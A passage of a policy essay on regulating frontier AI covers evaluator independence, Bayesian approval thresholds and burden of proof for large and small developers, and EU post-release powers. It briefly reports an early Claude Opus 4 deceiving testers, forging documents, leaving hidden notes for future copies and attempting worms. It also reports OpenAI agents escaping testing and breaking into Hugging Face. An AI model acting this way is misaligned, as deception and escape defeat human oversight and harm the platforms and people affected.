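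Unequal evidence causes problems even when disclosure is free. In the earlier example of repeated tests, the best of 40 results for a model with a true score of 50 averaged about 60.8. Suppose L submits that result and a campaign group submits the worst of its own four, which averages about 44.9. A regulator that takes the midpoint will arrive at about 53, which is about 3 points too high, because L had more results to choose from.

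Giving both sides equal time doesn't fix this. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which one in five observations equals 9 and the rest equal 4, so the true average is 5. One side shows only 9s and the other only 4s. An audience that sees equal numbers of each will take the average to be 6.5, because it gives the rare 9s as much weight as the common 4s.

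The proposed remedy for selective reporting is to fix the weight of each item before anyone knows the results, and to give no weight to items that are withheld. Suppose each side registers 100 equally weighted tests, of which 20 score nine and 80 score four. The side that wants a high figure reports only its nines, and the other reports only its fours. The 100 reported results average 5, the same as the full set of 200.

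Cao and Sun assume an audience that averages whatever it sees without asking what is missing, and a trained reviewer should do better. Equal weights also work reliably only if both sides draw on the same kind of evidence. If L has laboratory trials and the campaign group has user complaints, equal weights may be wrong. The remedy is still useful for public hearings, where many people in the audience won't allow for selection. Organisers could list every registered test and show which results are missing.

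### Who picks the auditor and who pays

The best evidence on paid reviewers comes from an experiment on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat already required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

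The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the existing audit system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund, and sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

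Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many auditors had reported figures just below the limit. So out of every 100 plants, 93 got a clean report, and at least 52 of those were breaking the limit. If a regulator knew nothing else about a plant, a clean report should have lowered its estimate of the chance of a violation only from 59% to about 56%.

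Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones improved. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the difference didn't come from hiring firms that were more honest.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because three of them were made at the same time. An AI regulator that copied only the central fund might get much less benefit. Repeat measurements also work better for smoke than for AI. An engineer can put another probe in a chimney, but a second team testing a model for deception may get a different answer because it thought of different scenarios. Refusal rates on a fixed set of requests are more like smoke readings, so the regulator could re-check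 those first.

### When the developer's staff certify for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long delegated some of its work to employees of aircraft makers. These employees know the aircraft, and the FAA could hardly replace them. In 2019 its acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself.

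Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor led an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but the FAA engineers responsible for certifying it had incomplete information about the change.

The FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing as the project went on. According to the US transport department's inspector general, it initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

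According to the House transportation committee's final report on the Boeing 737 MAX (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and considered the result catastrophic. At least four authorised representatives, the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA, knew about this, and none told the FAA. In Boeing's 2016 survey of such employees, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

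Delegation alone doesn't explain the failure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled the agency's own specialists after Boeing objected, so keeping the work inside the agency wouldn't necessarily have helped. Flying also became far safer during the decades when the FAA delegated work. But the case does show that employees who know about a danger may not tell the regulator, even when they have a formal duty to represent it.

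Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees may act for it and penalised manufacturers that pressured them. An AI regulator that used L's staff in this way would need similar rules, including rules that let those staff contact it directly and give it a say in whether L could dismiss them. It should also not delegate any question on which the whole case depends. S has eight people working on safety and probably couldn't spare anyone for such a role, and anyone it did appoint would be checking close colleagues' work.

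Embedded evaluation gives outsiders the access of an employee. The AI Office plans a workshop on it for January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. The evaluators might see training data, monitoring systems, incident records and models that the developer uses only internally. Over a long stay, they could come to think like the developer's staff, and the Office has asked whether to rotate them and impose cooling-off periods.

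### The EU's rule on external evaluators

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a model for systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A developer doesn't need external evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. It also doesn't need them if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and failed to appoint any. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

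The chapter's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The think tank interface's *Position Statement*, written while the Code was still in draft, similarly proposed allowing an exemption only after a four-week search. It also proposed a scheme for accrediting evaluators. But a developer can easily arrange for its search to fail. S could offer €50,000 for work that costs €2 million, and L could offer plenty of money on terms that no careful evaluator would sign. The AI Office should therefore check the payment and terms offered, as well as how long the call was open.

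Evaluators who do get the job have fairly strong rights on paper:

- Where appropriate, they should be able to examine the model's internal workings and test the version with the fewest safeguards.
- The developer may not store or analyse their tests without permission.
- The Model Report must include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why the developer chose them.
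- Once the model is on the market, the developer must give enough outside evaluators free access to it, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. It may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and it can normally delay their findings by no more than 30 business days.

To count as qualified, an evaluator needs relevant expertise and good information security, and must agree to protect commercial secrets, but none of these conditions concerns who pays the evaluator. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, attended by experts from 19 organisations, the AI Office proposed scoring evaluators on independence as well as qualification. It wants them to be free from the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, records that the proposal was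 generally well received, but that participants suggested clarifications, including to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office says that these are its current views and may change.

The proposal covers evaluators whom developers hire. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) excluded experts whom the Commission itself may appoint to evaluate a model. Separate rules apply to those experts. These rules should cover shareholdings as well as recent jobs, since someone who left L's safety team years ago might still own shares in L.

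A combined score could also hide an evaluator's lack of independence. An evaluator that gets nine out of ten for expertise and two for independence would average 5.5, which looks tolerable. The AI Office would do better to set a minimum for each and publish the two scores separately.

American developers have made a looser promise. In September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document committing their companies to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). NPR reported that without uniform rules, evaluators face an imbalance of power and possible conflicts of interest. Some evaluators limit these conflicts by refusing fees. METR, for example, has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access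 and computing credits, and it still depends on developers to grant that access.

### Losing access

Government testers don't depend on developers for money, but they too may need permission to test. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first giving Britain's AISI access. It was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, but that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

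Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their next models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. The models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. A senior American official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had confirmed the request to ITPro by the time ITPro published its article.

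In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list the others. The Indian Express quoted him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The European Commission also had trouble getting access to a model earlier in the year. OpenAI offered it access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model for security work, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about the first Mythos model had not produced an offer, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. AISI had already tested Mythos by then. A few months later AISI was denied access to Mythos 5.1, so neither Britain's good relations with developers nor the size of the EU's market had secured lasting access.

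Article 92 of the AI Act now gives the EU's AI Office the legal power to access models and evaluate them itself, but the Office also needs people who can use that access. In July 2025 it invited bids for €9 million of outside technical help, mostly for specific types of systemic risk, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). An American developer could still face conflicting requests from EU and US authorities.

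Voluntary access can also affect what testers write. A tester that expects to need L's permission next year has a reason to soften this year's criticism, even though it is publicly funded. And if L can refuse access but S can't, because it needs AISI's endorsement to win customers, S's model will be examined more thoroughly. The regulator should note who refused access and why. A developer's own refusal deserves more suspicion than one its government requested, but in both cases no independent tester has examined the model.

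### A review that qualified a developer's conclusion

In early 2025 Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It gave the model goals and put it in situations where deception would help achieve them. The model deceived people so often that Apollo advised against releasing that version, even inside the company. In some tests the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading computer worms, though these attempts would probably not have worked in practice.

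Anthropic published Apollo's advice in the technical report that accompanied the model in May 2025. Anthropic agreed that the early version had serious problems, and released a later version after further training that it believed had largely fixed them. The review gave readers a reason to ask what had changed between the two versions, though it didn't block the model's release. It was useful partly because Apollo saw the model early, while Anthropic could still retrain it.

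A finding about an early version can't show that the released one is safe. If L reports that it has fixed a fault, the regulator should ask the evaluator who found it to test the fix, including some new scenarios in case L trained the model on the old ones. Even then, the result may not hold in other settings. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the test's specific settings.

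### Choosing evaluators for a rich developer and a poor one

Suppose L's and S's models both need an external test of biological risk, which costs €2 million per model. Five evaluators are qualified to run it. Three of them get more than half their income from L, and S can't afford any of the five.

The three that depend on L have an obvious reason to go easy on L's model. They may also have a reason to be hard on S's, since their main customer would benefit from the delay. The regulator should therefore keep them away from both. For a threshold, it could borrow from the EU's rules on auditing banks and listed companies, which require extra safeguards when one client supplies more than 15% of an auditor's fees for three years running. The procedure might then go as follows:

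1. Every evaluator that wants to be eligible declares its income from each developer, its staff's shareholdings and recent jobs, and any work it is bidding for.
2. The regulator writes the questions and the minimum tests. L and S can correct factual errors but can't remove a test.
3. The regulator draws an evaluator at random for each model from those below the threshold. A developer can object to a specific conflict of interest, but can't choose a replacement.
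4. A central fund pays a flat fee agreed in advance, whatever the result.
5. A second team repeats a random tenth of the measurements, and the evaluator earns a bonus for accuracy.
6. The evaluator sends its report to the regulator and the developer at the same time, and may publish it after a fixed period. The regulator can hold back dangerous details.
7. For a year or two afterwards, the evaluator and the staff who did the work may not accept jobs or contracts from either developer.

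The two tests and the repeat measurements would cost about €4.4 million, before bonuses. If developers paid into the fund in proportion to revenue, S, with €20 million a year, would pay about €8,800, and L, with €10 billion, would pay the rest. L could fairly object to paying for a competitor's test. Taxpayers could cover S's share instead, or lend S the money. Independence depends on L being unable to stop paying when it dislikes a report.

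The AI Office couldn't impose all of this now because the Code lets developers choose their own evaluators. It could make the procedure voluntary and give more weight to reports that follow it. It would have more control over experts the Commission appoints under Article 92. The central fund would probably need new legislation.

A random draw between two evaluators is also weak protection, because L could court both of them. The regulator can enlarge the pool by accepting university teams and foreign government institutes, and by promising enough work for new firms to hire staff. Until then, it may sometimes have to use an evaluator that depends on L. In those cases, the regulator's own staff should choose the tests, watch some of them being run and repeat the most important ones. The regulator should also treat any favourable result as an upper bound on how well L's model would do in an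 independent evaluation.

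## Deciding when doubt remains

Good outside tests reduce a regulator's doubt about a model but rarely remove it. How much doubt the regulator should accept depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that approving an unsafe system costs society 50 times as much as refusing a safe one. Let p be the chance that the system is unsafe, given all the evidence. Approving then has an expected cost of 50p. Refusing has an expected cost of 1 − p, because it is a mistake only if the system is safe. The regulator should approve when:

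50p < 1 − p, which means p < 1/51

The threshold for refusal is about a 2% chance that the system is unsafe, so the standard of proof is about 98% confidence that it is safe. If a false approval were ten times as harmful as a false refusal, the threshold would be 1 in 11, and if it were 1,000 times as harmful, 1 in 1,001. The law article *Burden of Proof* similarly examines which standard in court would best serve social welfare.

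Elected politicians should set the ratio of 50, or at least approve it, because no test can determine how to weigh deaths, lost cures, damaged businesses and much else. If regulators set it, they may give too much weight to the errors people can see. Carpenter and Ting's *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* gives an example of each kind of error from American drug regulation. An FDA scientist estimated that the painkiller Vioxx, which the agency had approved, caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths. Critics blamed the late arrival of a heart drug for more than 10,000 deaths a year, but they didn't use a rigorous statistical method. Both figures are disputed, but only in the Vioxx case could people identify patients who took the drug and died.

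For the worst disasters, approving an unsafe model could do 100,000 or more times as much harm as rejecting a safe one. At a ratio of 100,000, approval is justified only if the chance that the model is unsafe is below 1 in 100,001. No test in this field can show that, so approval would have to rest on safeguards that work even if the model is dangerous.

### Two developers and one threshold

Suppose that large developers like L and small developers like S submit unsafe systems at the same rate, one in ten. Safe systems always pass their developers' tests. L's tests catch 95% of unsafe systems and S's catch 60%. Both developers report that their systems passed.

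Out of 1,000 systems like L's, 900 are safe and pass. Of the 100 unsafe ones, five also pass, so the chance that a passing system is unsafe is 5 in 905, or 0.6%. With S's weaker tests, 40 of the unsafe systems pass, so the chance rises to 40 in 940, or 4.3%. At a threshold of 1 in 51, or about 2%, the regulator should approve L's system and refuse S's.

Now suppose an external evaluator runs one more test on S's system, and the test catches 60% of the unsafe systems that S's own tests missed. Only 16 unsafe systems get through both S's tests and the evaluator's, and the risk falls to 1.7%, so S passes.

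L's result also depends on its honesty. If L hid 30% of its failed results, about 28 of the 95 unsafe systems that its tests caught would appear to have passed. Together with the five that its tests missed, they would raise the risk to 3.6%, and L would fail.

| Evidence | Unsafe systems that appear to pass, out of 100 | Chance that a passing system is unsafe | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| L's tests, fully reported | 5 | 0.6% | Approve |
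| S's tests, fully reported | 40 | 4.3% | Refuse |
| S's tests and an independent test | 16 | 1.7% | Approve |
| L's tests, with 30% of failures hidden | 33.5 | 3.6% | Refuse |
| The same, and an independent test | 13.4 | 1.5% | Approve |

L can't hide the result of the independent test, so the test brings L below the threshold even if L isn't fully honest. One cheap test from a trustworthy source can therefore matter as much as L's much better laboratory.

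### Which assumptions matter most

If one system in ten is unsafe, and approving an unsafe system is 50 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, a developer passes only if its evidence would expose at least 82% of unsafe systems. Regulators can easily use this calculation to see how far each assumption can change before the decision does.

L's honesty is one of the most important factors. Its tests catch 95% of problems, which leaves some room for concealment, but L fails if it would hide more than about 14% of its failures. So the regulator can refuse L without believing that it habitually lies.

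S's approval depends heavily on how independent the extra test is of S's own tests. The extra test has to catch at least 55% of the unsafe systems that S's tests missed, and those are probably the hardest to catch. A test that catches 60% of all unsafe systems might catch only 30% of these, which would leave the risk at 3%. The evaluator should therefore look for faults that S didn't look for, or use different methods to look for the same ones.

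The starting figure of one in ten is a guess, because nobody has counted how many frontier models are unsafe. Assuming L is honest, it would pass even if the true figure were 28%. S would fail if the figure were above 11%, even with the extra test. A regulator that approves both should watch S's model more closely, since S passed by a much smaller margin.

The assumption that safe systems always pass affects the risk less. If one safe system in ten failed, the risk from S's system before the extra test would rise only from 4.3% to 4.7%. But the regulator would refuse 90 of the 900 safe systems, which would matter a great deal to their developers.

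Somebody has to check L's claim that its testers find 95% of dangerous faults. The regulator could plant dangerous faults in harmless test models and see how many the testers find. If they found 19 out of 20, the regulator could be 95% confident only that they catch at least 78%, which is below the required 82%. Finding 38 out of 40 would raise that figure to 85%. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so even 85% could be too high.

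### How the rule changes what developers do

So far we have treated the evidence as fixed, but developers decide how much to collect once they know what the regulator wants. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a company that pays for research and wants approval whether or not its product is good. The results are public, and the company can stop the research at any time.

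If the company can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request, it stops gathering evidence as soon as the regulator is just willing to approve, which in the example above is when the risk falls to 1 in 51. A regulator that can keep asking for more evidence will require a higher standard, because it benefits from the research without paying for it. But the company expects this and gives up sooner when early results are disappointing.

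Suppose approval is worth €4 million to S and another round of tests costs €3 million. If S thinks it has an 80% chance of meeting the announced standard, the tests are worth €3.2 million to it, so it runs them. If it expects the regulator to ask for more each time, its chance of approval might fall to 60%. The tests would then be worth €2.4 million, less than they cost, and S would drop a model that may well be safe.

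Henry and Ottaviani found that the regulator does better by committing to a standard before the research starts. It would choose a more lenient standard than it would insist on when deciding case by case, and both sides gain. The standard still shouldn't fall below the point where the two kinds of error balance, because the regulator would then lose more from approvals than it gains. They compare this arrangement with the American drug system after 1962, when the FDA gained the power to set standards for each stage of testing.

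There are exceptions. If research is expensive enough, society can do better by giving the company more control, because otherwise the company abandons too many good products. A regulator that counts the company's costs as well as the public's may sometimes prefer a stricter standard, to discourage long testing of unpromising products. The model also assumes that every result is public, which is far from true in AI.

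Carpenter and Ting studied a firm that knows more than the regulator about its product's quality and can run up to two public experiments before it applies. They assume that experiments cost large firms less. Their model predicts different errors for different firms:

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Little experimentation before applying | More bad products approved | More good products refused |
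| Long experimentation before applying | More good products refused | More bad products approved |

When a small firm applies early, the regulator suspects that the firm skipped experiments because they were too expensive, so it refuses more often, sometimes wrongly. When a small firm keeps experimenting despite the expense, the regulator infers that the firm believes in its product, and can trust it too much. A large firm that has experimented for a long time looks suspicious because it could have applied sooner.

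Carpenter and Ting tested the predictions about bad approvals on about 25 years of FDA decisions. They found consistent support for the less intuitive prediction, that under particular conditions errors become rarer as firms get larger. The evidence is observational, and AI developers' experiments are mostly private. Still, an AI regulator could take the table as a warning against refusing S too readily after a short round of tests, or approving S merely because it has spent a long time testing.

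### One standard or two

The best argument for a lower standard for small developers is that wrongly refusing them does more harm than wrongly refusing large ones. A refusal that L can survive may force S to close, leading to the losses from a smaller market described earlier. If those losses are large, the ratio of 50 is too high for S.

However, this argument works only if wrongly refusing S would cause large losses. For the regulator to accept S's original risk of 4.3%, the ratio would have to fall to 22.5, which means those losses would have to be 2.2 times what the regulator had assumed. An independent test would bring S's risk below the ordinary threshold without the regulator having to assume larger losses.

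Having fewer users can justify lighter testing of some risks, but not a lower standard. If S has a tenth as many users as L, a false approval does about a tenth as much harm and a false refusal loses about a tenth as much benefit, so the ratio of harm to lost benefit hardly changes. For biological weapons, where one user could do all the damage, only the benefits shrink, so the ratio would rise to 500 and justify a stricter standard for S.

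The best argument for a single standard is that a victim is harmed equally whichever company built the model. Out of every 1,000 systems like S's, the lower standard would let through 40 unsafe ones, while the ordinary standard, with the extra test, would let through 16. A lower standard would also tempt large companies to work through small ones, as an exemption by size would.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that an organisation's ability to handle scrutiny probably grows with its resources, including its computing power, and that compliance would cost a small fraction of what a frontier model costs to develop. This argument is convincing for a firm that spends billions on training, but weaker for one that reaches the frontier cheaply. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his proposals depends on training remaining expensive.

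A single maximum risk is therefore the better rule, with help for small developers that can't afford to show they meet it. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, however, the regulator should commit to a standard that brings out the whole truth when research is free, and to a more lenient one when it is expensive. So the regulator could reasonably ask L to go well below 1 in 51 when another test would cost it little, while accepting 1 in 51 from S.

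### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle the question. In the worked example, the burden falls on the developer because, without any tests, the chance that a system is unsafe is 10%, well above the threshold, so the regulator refuses approval. If only one system in 100 were unsafe, the regulator would approve an untested system, and anyone who objected would have to produce evidence.

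Economists have asked who should carry the burden of proof when both sides could produce evidence. *Disclosure of evidence and resolution of disputes* (Sobel 2009, first published in 1985) considers a judge who must decide between two parties whose claims each have some value to society. In 1994 Hyun Song Shin argued that the better-informed party should carry the heavier burden. If that party produces no evidence, the most likely explanation is that the facts are against it, whereas a poorly informed party may not have found the evidence.

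Cost is another reason to put the burden of proof on developers. Hay, a legal scholar, proposed allocating the burden to minimise the combined cost of handling disputes and deciding them wrongly. If the regulator had to prove that models were dangerous, it would have to investigate all 1,000 because it wouldn't know which 100 were unsafe, and it would have less access than the developers have. If developers must prove safety, some of those with unsafe models will know they are unsafe and won't apply.

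The commission in *Disclosure of Information in Regulatory Proceedings* also learns something from whether an applicant presents evidence at all. A regulator can infer less from missing evidence when the applicant is S than when it is L, because S may have been unable to afford the test. S should therefore be able to meet part of its burden by letting the regulator arrange a test that S can't afford.

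Lawyers may widen the gap between L and S. Che and Severinov (2017) found in *Disclosure and Legal Advice* that expert advice has no effect on the outcome if lawyers disclose everything favourable. It can help the client if the lawyer can credibly advise holding back some favourable evidence, or if advice is expensive. L can afford such advice more easily than S can. If the regulator explained plainly what counts as proof, S would get some of the same help for free.

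Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, reached a different conclusion by considering how trials affect behaviour before any dispute begins. He found that when a dispute is about one party's conduct, putting the burden of proof on the other party gives the strongest incentives. This seems more relevant to punishment than to approval. A developer seeking approval should have to prove that its model is safe, but a regulator that wants to fine a developer for hiding results should have to prove that the developer hid them.

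### Decisions made against a deadline

A regulator with an announced standard can still decide badly if it runs out of time. Deadlines matter especially to small developers, because S may not survive a long wait. The best evidence on the dangers of deadlines comes from American drug approval. Under agreements with the industry that began in 1992, companies pay fees and the FDA promises to decide on most new drugs within a fixed time. By 2008 the target was 90% within ten months, or six for priority drugs. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

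In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved just before these deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA found errors in their data. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted missing four or five severe warnings but replied that the FDA's own records also omitted many. In his revised figures for drugs approved between 1993 and 2005, 15% of the 88 approved near a deadline later received the FDA's most severe warning or left the market, compared with 5% of the other 226.

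These percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few corrections can noticeably change the result. Drugs that raise difficult questions may also take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. These drugs could have more problems later even if reviewers never rushed.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found the same pattern in a longer series of approvals. Decisions clustered just before deadlines, and the drugs approved then had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from advisory committees suggested that deadlines shortened the last stage of discussion, when the agency settles warnings and plans for managing risk. *Time Enough for Safety* (Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli) objected that this analysis still contained data errors and left out other obvious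 explanations. After correcting for both, it found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so both sides had a reputation to defend.

Later evidence makes rushing more plausible. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at these times had more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths. The date itself doesn't make a drug more dangerous, although regulators might leave certain kinds of drug until these periods.

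It is fairly clear that regulators hurry before deadlines, but less clear how much harm this does. An AI regulator could keep the deadline for S's sake, but if an important question is still open by then, the model should get a restricted release until someone answers it. Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a summary by Cohen and colleagues, suggests two other remedies: spreading approvals more evenly over time, and holding back some approvals from busy periods for a second review.

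### Between yes and no

Of 1,000 systems like S's that have passed their developers' tests, about 43 are unsafe. The table compares four decisions, counting the harm from a false refusal as one unit and the harm from a false approval as 50.

| Decision | Unsafe systems that reach full release | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all | 43 | About 2,130 |
| Refuse all | 0 | About 960 |
| Approve those that pass an independent test | 17 | About 850, plus the tests |
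| Start with a limited release, then approve if no fault appears | 13 | About 820 |

The last row assumes that a limited release exposes 70% of unsafe systems, that each unsafe system costs two units while its use is restricted, and that delaying a safe system costs a tenth of a unit. The independent test saves about a tenth of a unit per system compared with refusal. If a false refusal costs society €100 million, the test is worth up to about €11 million.

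A limited release works only if it contains the harm. If one early user of an unsafe system could do the full damage, the total in the last row would rise to about 2,220, which is worse than approving everything at once. The same is true if S publishes its model's parameters, because nobody can recall the copies. A limited release is therefore much better suited to faults that show up gradually, such as bad advice or unreliable behaviour, than to the risk of a system helping someone make biological weapons.

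A regulator can also attach conditions, such as a ban on certain uses or a requirement to keep a safeguard switched on. Belfield's proposed "release gate" would let regulators require more tests, safeguards or training before authorising a model. An expiry date is useful when the evidence will become outdated. It also keeps the burden of proof on the developer, which must provide new evidence to continue. S's approval should expire sooner than L's because its margin is small.

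Conditions need enforcement, and the evidence on how well drug regulators enforce them is mixed. According to The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health website, FDA staff reported that 88% of the studies the agency required after approval were on their original schedule in 2015, but the agency admitted that it had never fined a company for failing to do one. FDA's *Non-Compliance Letters under 505B(d)(1) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* lists 207 letters about overdue studies, mostly in children. The agency had allowed companies to postpone some of these studies until after approval. A 2007 law gave the FDA stronger powers to demand studies and change warnings. Yet AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* reports that a review of 560 drugs found no overall change in the time to a drug's first safety action, although some actions came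 earlier.

An AI regulator could avoid some of these problems by letting permissions lapse without a new decision when a developer breaks a commitment. If S promises a second test within six months and doesn't deliver it, its permission should end this way. Otherwise, the regulator would have to take a popular product away from its users, which is much harder than declining to renew a permission.

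Penalties for misleading evidence matter most for L. Suppose L would gain €200 million by hiding a failed test, and S would gain €5 million. The EU's maximum fine would be €300 million for L and €15 million for S. To make hiding the test unprofitable, the regulator would have to catch L at least two times in three, and S at least one time in three. If the maximum fine can't be raised, the regulator should spend more of its checking time on L.

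### What the AI Office can do after release

The EU's AI Office doesn't approve models before they go on sale, so it can't attach a condition or an expiry date to an approval, but it can get some of the same results once a model is on sale.

| Choice | What is possible in the EU after release |
|---|---|
| Limited release | The Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
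| Conditions | It can request safeguards if an evaluation raises a serious concern, or make commitments that a provider offers binding |
| Expiry | The Office can ask for an updated Model Report when the original justification no longer holds |
| Monitoring | The Office can question providers, evaluate models, and receive incident reports and complaints |
| Penalties | The Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer |

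The Office can learn of problems from others besides providers. Businesses that build a model into their own products have a legal right to complain about its provider, and Mondaq notes that a well-supported complaint can give the Office grounds for an inquiry. Mätzler reports that the Office has opened a channel for these businesses, along with tools for whistleblowers and other complaints.

The Commission's follow-up to the summer's break-ins shows why it needs sources other than the companies themselves. On 6 November 2026 it sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Both companies had reported incidents, but Virkkunen said the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were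 doing. In the best-known case, two OpenAI models produced more than 700 agents that together broke into Hugging Face, a platform for programmers.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Office asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. The Office also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A regulator that has to revise an estimate should ask questions like these. If L had predicted that its models couldn't escape from a test, an escape should lower the regulator's confidence in L's other predictions as well as in that model. Uuk also reports an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to use its full range of powers and to build the capacity to check what providers say about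 themselves.

It is not yet clear how far those powers reach, because the models escaped during testing and the AI Act exempts some research. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers such escapes at all, and lawyers disagree, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

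According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, they also said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026, though the decision could slip to January. Officially, the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.
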